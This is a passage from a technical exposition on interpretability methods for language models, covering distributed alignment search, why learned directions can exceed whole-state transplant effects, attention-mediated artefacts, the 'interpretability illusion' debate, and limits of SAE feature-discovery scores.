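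Most published experiments intervene at a single position in one layer, so the output also depends on positions that still hold the base run's content. Tanyel and Ayvaz's running example is a movie review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", whose negative counterpart changes both the adjective and the verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, transplanting either word's state at layer 2 moves the answer about half as far as transplanting the whole layer. G can also exceed T at such incomplete sites. In Pythia-410m, transplanting the states of both words gives up to 121.7% of T, because the mixture of the two runs moves the output further than the complete source run does. G is therefore the right reference for a subspace's effect at these sites.

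### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two states, and let w be the gradient of z with respect to the state, taken halfway between them. If the state changes by a small vector v, z changes by approximately wᵀv. Transplanting along a unit direction d changes the state by d(dᵀΔ), so its effect is

e(d) ≈ (wᵀd)(dᵀΔ)

The factor wᵀd measures how strongly the output responds to the direction, and dᵀΔ measures how much the two runs differ along it. The product equals dᵀ(wΔᵀ)d, where wΔᵀ is the n × n matrix with entry w_iΔ_j in row i and column j. Tanyel and Ayvaz average this matrix over all pairs (written E) and make it symmetric by replacing each matrix A with ½(A + Aᵀ), which leaves dᵀAd unchanged. This gives

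M = sym E[wΔᵀ] and e(d) = dᵀMd

where e(d) is now the mean effect over the pairs. The whole-state transplant changes the state by Δ, so its mean effect is E[wᵀΔ]. This is the sum of M's diagonal entries, called the trace of M.

The trace is the same in every perpendicular coordinate system. For any n mutually perpendicular unit directions,

e(d₁) + e(d₂) + … + e(d_n) = trace(M) = G

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect exceeds the whole exactly when the effects of the others have a negative sum. Transplanting the others would then move the output back towards the base answer. The largest effect of any single direction is the largest eigenvalue of M, and the largest effect of a rank-k subspace is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. M depends only on the network and the pairs, so these values are fixed before any training. These results hold to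 first order, so they ignore how the gradient changes between the two states.

For example, suppose the state has two numbers, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The two runs differ only in the first number, but the output responds equally to both numbers. M then has rows (1, ½) and (½, 0), and its eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207.

| Direction transplanted | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
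| (1, 0), the difference between the runs | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71), the output gradient | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (0.92, 0.38), halfway between those two | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| (−0.38, 0.92), perpendicular to the halfway direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The whole-state transplant has an effect of 1. The halfway direction has a larger effect, even though it copies less of the first number, because it also raises the second number by 0.354. The second number is the same in both runs, so the transplant should not change it. The remainder moves the output back only because it undoes this change, not because any part of the network suppresses the answer.

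An excess can also arise because the network itself contains opposing contributions. Suppose that Δ = (1, 1) and w = (2, −1). Both numbers now differ between the runs, and the second works against the source's answer. Transplanting the whole state has an effect of 2 − 1 = 1, while transplanting the first number alone has an effect of 2, because the candidate direction isolates one of the two contributions. The decomposition applies to both examples, so it cannot by itself show whether an excess comes from the network or from the choice of direction.

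### How large the excess can get

When every pair contrasts the same two answers, the output gradient just before the output points in almost the same direction for all of them. A single angle then determines how large the excess can get. Let θ be the angle between that gradient and the mean change in the state. For a unit direction in the plane of these two vectors, at an angle φ from the mean change,

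e(d)/G = cos φ · cos(θ − φ) / cos θ

The ratio is 1 at φ = 0, which is the mean difference, and again at φ = θ, which is the output gradient. To first order, both therefore have the same effect as the whole-state transplant. Every direction between them has a larger effect, and the ratio peaks halfway, at

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45°, the formula gives 1.207, as in the example. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° in trained models. Its cosine is about 0.18, so the best single direction should have about 3.3 times the total effect. Half of the measured angles lay between 73.1° and 83.2°, which give ratios from about 2.2 to 4.7. At angles this wide, most of the difference between the two final states does not affect the choice between the two answers.

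When the pairs share one gradient direction, a higher rank does not raise the maximum effect. By the same formula, training for the largest effect should produce the same excess at rank 64 as at rank 1.

### Changing only the training objective

DAS normally minimises cross-entropy, which reaches zero only when the model assigns probability 1 to the source's answer. The model rarely does this even on the source input, so a larger effect still lowers the loss after the transplant has reproduced the source run. The logit difference that Tigges and colleagues used as their objective has no upper limit. A squared error between the transplant's effect and T, by contrast, is smallest when the two match.

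Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives at the last state before the output, where G is exactly T. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, which gave 1,168 usable cases. In each case they trained single directions from the same three random starting points and changed only the objective.

When trained with cross-entropy, DAS produced an effect larger than the total effect, T, in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases, and each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. With squared error, the median distance from T was 3.0%. A third objective, which matches the source run's whole distribution over next tokens, gave median effects between 0.91 and 1.06 times T. In the thirteen models that don't cap their logits, the angle predicted the largest achievable effect before training, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% per model.

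Most of the exceptions also fit the theory. DAS failed to exceed T in only 28 of the 1,124 cases where some direction clearly had an effect above T. In 27 of the 28, the base answer is always "ever", to which the models give a very low probability (a median of 0.3% to 0.6%). Making an improbable answer even less probable can raise the log odds a great deal but hardly lowers cross-entropy, so training misses much of the available effect. On a task with twenty different names as answers, the pairs do not share a gradient direction, and no single direction reached T. At rank 16, DAS exceeded T on this task too.

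The squared-error result would be weak evidence on its own. A method designed to match T will usually produce an effect close to T if some direction can, whatever the reason for the excess under cross-entropy. The output gradient is a better comparison because it is not chosen to produce a particular effect. In the 798 cases with two answers, its median effect was 1.000 times T, as the theory predicts.

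Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested the better explanation for an excess, that some other feature pushes the output away from the answer. The change of noun might do this in CausalGym's agreement tasks, where the subject changes in both noun and number, for example from "minister" to "senators". They built new pairs that change only the number, and DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases, by about as much as before. This rules out the change of noun as the cause, but not an opposing feature of the plural form itself.

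Testing on new examples is not enough to remove the excess. On new sentence templates for a task with two names, the effect of DAS exceeded T in all 13 cases. Held-out pairs can reveal a direction that is fitted to particular words, but they don't correct one that pushes every pair too far. When the test sentences had a different construction, the excess often disappeared, and the median effect fell to 0.45 times T. The excess also grew with model size. From the smallest to the largest of three models in the same family, the effect of DAS relative to T rose by a median of 16% to 29%, depending on the task.

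### At sites inside the network

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of DAS throughout the sentence, in every second layer of six models with up to a billion parameters. DAS exceeded the whole-state transplant at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input reaches. At those sites the median excess was 0.14 times T. DAS exceeded the transplant at 94% to 97% of sites on grammatical tasks, compared with 53% to 81% on factual recall, name identification and sentiment.

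A single position may be an unfair reference, because a site can affect the output only in combination with another part of the sentence. So they also measured how much the site's whole state adds when they transplant another part of the same layer with it. G* is the larger of this added effect and the site's effect on its own. Using G* as the reference hardly changed the result, and DAS was still above it at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although G* showed no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 0.04 times T.

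When DAS was trained with a squared-error loss that had each site's own G as its target, its effect followed G closely. With T as the target, which would require one position to reproduce the effect of the whole input, the same loss gave effects that exceeded G by a median of 0.09 times T. The target therefore matters more than the type of loss.

Untrained directions give the most direct evidence that the excess comes from where a direction points. Summed over the sites where the comparison makes sense, the mean difference had 0.88 times the effect of the whole-state transplant, the mean output gradient had 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times.

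The first-order theory is less accurate here than at the last state. At 4,894 sites, the effect of DAS exceeded the maximum that the eigenvalues predict. Most of the additional effect came from changes in attention.

### Learned directions can change where the model attends

An attention head at the last position assigns a score to each earlier position and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. The weights determine how much information the head takes from each position. Because each score depends on the state at its position, a transplant can change both the content at a site and how much attention the site receives.

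Let a be the gradient of a site's score with respect to its state. The whole-state transplant changes the score by aᵀΔ, and a transplant along d changes it by (aᵀd)(dᵀΔ). This is the formula for e(d) with a in place of w, so the largest possible change is ½(aᵀΔ + ‖a‖‖Δ‖). If the difference between the runs does not affect the score, then aᵀΔ = 0 and the whole-state transplant leaves the attention unchanged, but a transplant along a learned direction can still raise the score by ½‖a‖‖Δ‖. For a site that starts with 1% of the attention, with ‖a‖‖Δ‖ = 12, this raises the score by 6 and its share to about 80%. The edit is never larger than the natural difference Δ, so its size would not look unusual.

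To measure how much of an effect depends on such changes, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each transplant with all later attention weights fixed at their base-run values. Later positions could still receive information from the site, but the transplant could not change how much attention the site received. In the movie review, DAS at the verb in layer 10 had an effect of 0.86 times T, compared with 0.09 for the whole state. With attention frozen, the effect of DAS fell to 0.09, the same value as for the whole state without freezing.

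Freezing removed 58% of DAS's total excess over all sites, but only 10% of the total effect of the whole-state transplants. It removed 75% of DAS's effect at the sites where the whole state showed no significant positive effect. It removed nothing at the last state before the output, because no attention follows that state. The excess there comes entirely from the angle between the gradient and the mean change.

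An effect that runs through attention is not necessarily artificial, since networks also change their attention on ordinary inputs. But freezing the attention weights leaves nine-tenths of the whole-state effect in place, so on these inputs the network relies much less than DAS does on changing them. Freezing removed more than half of DAS's effect on tasks about words such as "any" and "ever", but only 16% to 26% on subject–verb agreement. The score formula explains how a learned direction can raise attention, but simpler quantities, such as the size of Δ, were equally good at predicting where this happened.

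### The CausalGym ranking

In CausalGym, a method's score for a layer is its average effect at the part of the sentence where it works best, and the overall score averages these over the layers. Arora and colleagues concluded that DAS consistently finds the directions with the largest causal effect. They also asked how much of its advantage comes from the flexibility of the training. As a control, they replaced the two correct answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give" and kept the division of the inputs into two classes. A method's selectivity is its effect on the original task minus its effect on this control. Their averages for Pythia-1b, in log odds, were:

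| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Whole-state transplant | 4.23 | 4.29 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Mean difference | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but the whole-state transplant and the probe are both more selective. In one task, "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" should be followed by "ever", and the same sentence with "The" instead of "No" should be followed by "never". DAS has an effect of 14.09 on this task but a selectivity of only 2.02, so it could steer the model towards "dog" and "give" almost as strongly as towards the correct answers. The whole-state transplant has an effect of 7.00 and the same selectivity. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's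 advantage to its access to the model's outputs during training.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores at all nine model sizes. The median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-state score was between 2.1 and 3.1 for effect and between 0.52 and 1.70 for selectivity. The selectivity ratio was above 1 only for the two smallest models.

They also found that the released code mistakenly swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences. The error is harmless when both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the end of the part being transplanted, as in ten of the 29 tasks. In the other 19, the code reads the wrong token for between 12% and 100% of the training pairs. The error affects the averages in the table, but not the "ever" task.

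Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code and re-ran the 19 tasks on the five models with up to 410 million parameters. The median score of the mean difference rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98, and probes reached 0.96–1.00. The correction therefore removed most of the apparent gap between these two methods and the whole state. PCA and k-means stayed between 0.12 and 0.36, so the error does not explain their low scores. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much as the whole state.

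Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether better sites could justify DAS's higher score. They rebuilt the benchmark's maps for six models and measured G* at the sites where DAS had its largest effect. G* there was about as large as the whole state's effect at its own best sites, so the gap between the two methods is almost entirely excess.

A map from Pythia-1b shows how this can mislead a researcher. The task is to choose between "any" and "some" depending on whether the sentence begins with "No" or "The". Arora and colleagues described the information moving from the first word to "that", then to the auxiliary "has" and finally to the main verb. Whole-state transplants confirm this route. Their effect is largest at the first word up to layer 3 and at the main verb from layer 9 onwards. But DAS still has its largest effect at the first word in layer 8. From layer 6, it gives 1.1 to 1.4 times T at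 that word, while the whole state gives at most 0.06. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of the DAS effect there. A researcher who relied on DAS alone would place the information at a word that has almost stopped contributing to the answer.

### The sentiment direction that scored 109.8%

The sentiment result's score of 109.8% is weaker evidence of an excess than it appears. Tigges and colleagues' code trains the direction on the adjective's state alone but tests it by transplanting along it at every position of a layer. Transplanting the whole state at all of those positions gives exactly 100%, so a score of 109.8%, if accurate, would be an excess.

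Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code on seven models, with only 22 to 28 test prompts for each. In Pythia-1.4b the direction scored 114.7%, with an uncertainty interval of 85.0% to 137.4% that accounts for choosing the best layer. This interval contains both 100% and the published score. The intervals for five of the other models also contain 100%, and the interval for the sixth lies entirely below it. The most striking result was 198.8% in Pythia-410m, where the interval of 91.9% to 271.0% includes 100% only because of a correction for the small sample.

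Tigges and colleagues described the directions their various methods found as noisy approximations of a single sentiment direction, because they are so similar. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine between the DAS direction and the mean difference is 0.87. But directions this similar can have quite different effects. If the output gradient lies at 60° to the mean difference, the direction halfway between the two has a cosine of 0.87 with the mean difference and, by the angle formula, 1.5 times its effect.

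### A three-step check and its limits

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect, e, alongside the whole-state transplant at the same site:

1. Measure G*, with an uncertainty interval. At a complete site it equals T and needs no separate measurement.
2. Report the ratio e/G*. If its interval lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and do not count the excess alone as stronger evidence about the site.
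3. If G* is not clearly above zero but e is, do not take e as evidence that the network uses the site.

In every case they also repeat the transplant with attention frozen. The check needs at most five runs with a transplant per test pair at each site, and no gradients. These are their results for the movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, in multiples of T:

| Site | Learned effect e | G* | e/G* | e with attention frozen |
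|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | not defined | 0.006 |

When effects are compared with the effect of transplanting the whole state, "sweet" at layer 8 looks like a better location for sentiment than "cherished" at layer 10, even though "cherished" has the larger effect.

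The check measures only the size of an effect, so a direction can pass it and still work through a pathway the model does not normally use. In the two-number example, transplanting the output gradient has exactly the same effect as transplanting the whole state, so the gradient passes with a ratio of 1, yet transplanting it changes a number that is identical in both runs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

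A ratio above 1 also does not prove that a direction is wrong. Tanyel and Ayvaz point to a direction in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that lowered a logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state at the same site. The researchers who found it had other evidence that it was faithful to the model's computation. A ratio below 1 is also inconclusive, because G* can include an effect that the site produces only together with another part of the sentence.

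The reference can also be too low. G* covers transplants of at most two parts of the sentence at once, and only the last token of each, so it misses effects that need a wider combination. On some tasks, the whole state is also the wrong standard. For example, RAVEL includes pairs on which one attribute of an entity should change while the others stay the same, and a whole-state transplant fails on these because it replaces every attribute.

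## When a transplant works through a pathway the model does not normally use

A transplant along one direction changes the output only if the two runs differ along that direction and the output responds to it, as the formula for e(d) shows. But a direction is a sum of parts, and the runs can differ along one part while the output responds to another. The transplant then changes the output through a pathway that the model uses on neither input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and found cases of it in GPT-2.

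### A network that copies its input

Their smallest example is a linear network with three hidden numbers whose output equals its input. It multiplies the input x by (1, 0, 1), which gives the hidden state (x, 0, x), and then applies the output weights (0, 2, 1):

y = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The first hidden number varies with the input but has an output weight of zero, so Makelov, Lange and Nanda call its direction causally disconnected. The second has an output weight of 2 but is zero for every input, so they call its direction dormant. The third carries the input to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the total effect is 4.

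| Transplanted | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Transplanting the first or the second number alone doesn't change the output, but transplanting along their sum has the full effect. The two states differ by (4, 0, 4). The projection of this difference onto (1, 1, 0)/√2 is 4/√2, which comes entirely from the first number. The transplant adds that amount of the direction to the base state, raising the first and second numbers by 2 each. The first number doesn't affect the output, but the second is multiplied by 2, so the output rises by 4.

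The same happens for any pair of inputs. The second number becomes (x′ − x)/2, where x′ is the source input, and the output becomes 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The direction therefore has perfect interchange accuracy and exactly the same effect as the whole-state transplant, so neither score shows that the model does not normally use this pathway.

Training is likely to find such mixtures. If a direction combines cos α of the disconnected direction with sin α of the dormant one, the transplant changes the value along the dormant direction by cos α · sin α times the difference between the runs along the disconnected direction. This product is largest at 45°, where the two parts are equal.

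### Name order in GPT-2 small

To look for the illusion in a real model, Makelov, Lange and Nanda used the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 small should complete "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found a circuit for this task in which four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about whether the repeated name came first or second to the residual stream at the last token. Later heads, called name movers, read this information and copy the other name to the output. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

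Makelov, Lange and Nanda used DAS to train one direction in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The base and source prompts differed only in the order of the two names. "Mary" is the right answer to both, so the model should switch to "John" only if it combines the base prompt with the order signal from the source prompt. They measured how much the transplant lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", as a percentage of its original value. At 100% the preference for "Mary" is gone, and above 100% it has on average reversed.

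| Transplanted | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, only the part the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Transplanting only the MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, although transplanting the whole MLP activation slightly increases it. The difference arises from the direction's disconnected part, which lies in the null space of the MLP's output matrix, W_out. The MLP's 3,072 hidden activations reach the rest of the network only through this matrix, which turns them into 768 numbers. Its null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes within it have no effect on later layers.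 The learned direction had a component of length 0.65 in the null space and one of length 0.75 outside it, which is close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts.

Transplanting along the second component alone lowered the logit difference by only 13.5%. By a first-order calculation from these figures, the component that W_out discards accounted for about five-sixths of the difference between the runs along the learned direction. Consistent with this, the MLP's output normally differs little between the two name orders along the direction that the name movers read, but differs strongly after the transplant.

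The problem persisted with a larger subspace. Transplanting a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%. Makelov, Lange and Nanda then split each of its directions into two components and transplanted the 200-dimensional subspace that contains them all. This subspace includes the original one, yet transplanting it lowered the logit difference by only 17%. When the subspace includes both components separately, each receives the value it had in the source run, so a difference in one can no longer change the other.

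Makelov, Lange and Nanda also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output had the usual size, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This direction lowered the logit difference even more than the original. The illusion therefore doesn't require the layer to have learned anything about names. The hidden activations inherit the name order from the residual stream, and W_out can write in whatever direction the name movers read. Both should be true of any MLP between the heads that write a signal and those that read it. They therefore expect the illusion to be common, though they demonstrated it in only two settings.

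### Why they accepted the residual-stream direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda accepted the residual-stream direction after further checks.

They first repeated the split into components. Together, the later layers read every dimension of the residual stream, so there is no true null space at this point. They instead used the 192-dimensional subspace that the three main name mover heads read to determine where to attend. The learned direction had 91% of its length in that subspace, compared with about half for a random direction. Transplanting only the part in that subspace preserved most of the effect.

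Without training on the results of transplants, they also computed the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and transplanting along it lowered the logit difference by 111.5%. The two name orders were well separated along both directions.

Finally, they measured what each attention head and MLP writes along the DAS direction. Only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal wrote different amounts for the two orders. So the direction connects the heads known to write the signal with the heads known to read it, but the layer 8 MLP does not normally write along this direction.

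Makelov, Lange and Nanda recommend searching for subspaces in the residual stream because it is a bottleneck. Information from earlier components must pass through it to reach later layers at the same position, whereas information can bypass each MLP through the residual stream. But a direction can still mix parts in a bottleneck, as shown by the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found at the last state before the output. The more convincing checks relied on a circuit that other researchers had already worked out, and such a circuit is usually not available for a new behaviour.

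### Changing a fact in a layer that may not store it

The second setting was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Makelov, Lange and Nanda took 40 pairs of facts and, for each pair, trained a direction in an MLP's hidden activations so that a transplant along it would make the model give one fact's answer for the other. For example, a transplant from a prompt about the Colosseum would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These transplants worked, but their effect disappeared without the disconnected component, and transplanting the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

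These transplants are closely related to a method for editing facts permanently. The method, ROME, changes an MLP's output matrix from W_out to W_out + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. Let u_b and u_s be the MLP's hidden activations in the base and source runs. Transplanting along d changes the layer's output by

a = (dᵀ(u_s − u_b)) W_out d

If we use this vector as a and choose any b with bᵀu_b = 1, then (W_out + abᵀ)u_b = W_out u_b + a, so the edited weights give the same output at this token as the transplant did. The edit also applies at every other token, but with a suitable b it changed the model's predictions in almost the same way as the transplant.

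The reverse also holds approximately. In layers 20 to 35, changing activations along a single direction closely reproduced ROME's edits. When Makelov, Lange and Nanda removed that direction's disconnected component, the edits almost entirely stopped working.

Hase and colleagues had already found that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that do not seem to store it, and a dormant pathway would explain how. Using such a pathway is fine for an edit, since its purpose is to change the model, but a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact.

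### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Several of the researchers behind DAS rejected this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but regard the results as discoveries about how networks represent information. They argue that a layer's activations naturally vary in its null space too, so a good direction may well have a component there.

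They make the point with the three-number network. Its third number is the one that Makelov, Lange and Nanda consider correct, but the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a null-space component:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first component does not affect the output, since 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. If we discard it and transplant along the second, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction loses 80% of its effect, so the test would reject it.

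This calculation depends on the length of the remaining component, which is about 0.45, whereas the transplant formula requires a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the component, and they expect this to make the loss larger, but rescaling multiplies the effect by five and restores all of it.

The test still fails on this network, however, because the network has only one output. Whichever direction we start from, its component outside the null space points along the output weights (0, 2, 1). After rescaling, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 therefore also passes. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, while the correct direction keeps only 20%. The objection is right about this network, although its argument needs correcting. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where W_out has 768 outputs and the component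 outside the null space can point in many directions.

The small network cannot settle the dispute, because nothing in a linear network's behaviour gives a reason to prefer one set of hidden coordinates over another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda themselves show that rotating the network's hidden coordinates exchanges the roles of the directions. In the new coordinates, (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the input to the output, while one of the other two directions is disconnected and the other is dormant.

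Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a fall of about 50% in the logit difference can mean as little as a probability moving from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true in principle, but the logit difference in this task averages about 3.3, and a fall of 46.7% from there reduces the odds in favour of "Mary" from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. This is a substantial effect for one component, especially as four heads together write the signal.

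Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. The experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may represent nothing more general than "give the source's answer". They would train on many facts and test on others. The name-order experiment avoids this problem because its test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

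In their own search, Wu and colleagues found a direction with 70% interchange accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% in the MLP's activations. Accuracy was already 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, before the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order, so the two groups largely agree on where that information is.

They disagree about how to interpret a direction that works inside a component that seems not to matter. The component may play no part in the task, so that the transplant creates a new route. Or it may contain two subspaces whose contributions normally cancel, and the transplant changes only one. In the three-number network, the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 have effects of 4 and −4, so both descriptions fit. Wu and colleagues compare this to a program that computes x − x + x, which copies its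 input in two different ways.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda concede that they have no general definition of the true explanation. They consider cancellation less likely because it would have to occur in every MLP between the heads that write a signal and those that read it. Language models do contain attention heads that work against one another, but almost exact cancellation in so many layers would be surprising. The experiment with random weights seems the best evidence on their side. If an untrained layer yields an even stronger direction, finding one in the trained layer is no evidence that the layer learned to represent name order. Nobody disputes that the direction still steers the output. Atticus Geiger, who signed the reply, also co-authored the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which kept the word "illusion" in its title.

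### States that no input produces

On ordinary inputs, the three-number network's state always has the form (x, 0, x). The misleading transplant produced (3, 2, 1) and the correct one produced (1, 0, 5), neither of which any input can produce.

Grant and colleagues call such departures divergent representations and show that they are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If we combine the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), we get (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the disc. They prove that for almost any shape of natural region, copying coordinates between states will eventually produce a state outside it. The exception is a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

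They also measured the problem in trained models, using transplants along mean differences, SAE reconstructions and Boundless DAS. In each case, the intervened states differed from natural states more than natural states differed from one another. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid, because some divergence is harmless.

Let ψ be the rest of the network's computation and X the set of states of interest. A deviation v is harmless to that computation if

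ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to produce the predicted behaviour, or if it changes behaviour that the experiment does not measure.

Whether a divergence does harm also depends on the claim. For the source state (5, 0, 5), the three terms of the output sum are 0, 0 and 5. The transplanted state (1, 0, 5) gives the same three terms. The other transplanted state, (3, 2, 1), gives 0, 4 and 1, which add up to the same output. Its divergence is harmless to a claim about the final output, but not to a claim about how the network computes it. Distance from the natural states does not measure whether a transplant changes the terms.

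As a first remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training objective that keeps intervened states closer to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence produced by Boundless DAS without reducing its accuracy. In synthetic tasks, a version applied only to the causally relevant directions improved transplants on unfamiliar inputs. Neither version directly tests whether the remaining divergence matters to the claim.

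### Maps that can match a network to almost any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, so it can search only for flat subspaces. It may miss a variable that the network stores along a curve, for example. The obvious generalisation is to replace the rotation with any reversible map and keep the other steps of DAS.

The theorem by Sutter and colleagues that such maps can match any network to any algorithm rests on five assumptions:

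1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

Because every input has its own hidden state, a complicated enough map can in effect look up a state that produces the required answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs.

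Their experiments suggest that the problem still arises in practice. They trained reversible neural networks as maps and scored them on held-out pairs. On a task that compared two equality relations, rotations worked much less well in a small network's third layer than in its first. This difference had seemed to show where the network stored the relations. With the flexible neural maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. These maps also achieved more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

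One study tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task. The hypothesised algorithm identifies which of two sentence patterns the prompt follows and uses that to choose the name. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task, but less accurately than with the untrained models.

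Alignment failed for an algorithm that simply stores the first input. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, probably because even the flexible one was too small. How complex a map has to be is also informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose with the model's own. A high score from a simple map is therefore better evidence of what the model has learned than the same score from a complex one. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A simple map can also mislead, since the MLP illusion needs only one linear direction.

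### What activations and outputs leave undetermined

Researchers often select directions before they intervene. They record activations and outputs on many prompts and rank SAE features by a correlation, a difference of class means or a probe coefficient. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such data generally cannot determine an intervention's effect.

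Let F be the function that takes the activations to the output, and let V be the space spanned by all differences between the observed activations. Choose any vector ζ perpendicular to V and any observed activation x₁, and define a second function:

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁)

For every observed x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and any statistic computed from the data is the same for both functions. But if an intervention changes the activations by ū on average, its average effect under the second function is larger by ūᵀζ. Whenever ū has a component outside V, we can choose ζ to give the effect any size and either sign. This assumes that we know nothing else about F that would rule out the added term.

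In the three-number network, the states vary only along (1, 0, 1), and the output always equals the input. Output weights of (0, −2, 1) would fit those observations just as well as the real weights, (0, 2, 1). The misleading transplant raises the output from 1 to 5 with the real weights, but would lower it to −3 with the alternative weights.

Guo and colleagues found that, in four pairs of language models and SAEs, typical steering edits lay almost entirely outside the span of the observed differences. This is partly because they analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose differences span at most ten dimensions. A larger sample would span more dimensions, but the theorem would still apply to any direction in which the activations never vary.

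A researcher with access to the model's weights can use the gradient to compute the effect of a small edit. When Guo and colleagues removed single SAE features, the gradient predicted the sign of the change in output in 91% to 97% of the cases with any effect. Linear probes predicted it correctly in only 17% to 35%. A probe that reads only the last token position, for example, predicts no change from removing a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt.

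In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top feature in a statistical ranking hardly changed this probability. Removing the 23rd feature raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient closely predicted both results.

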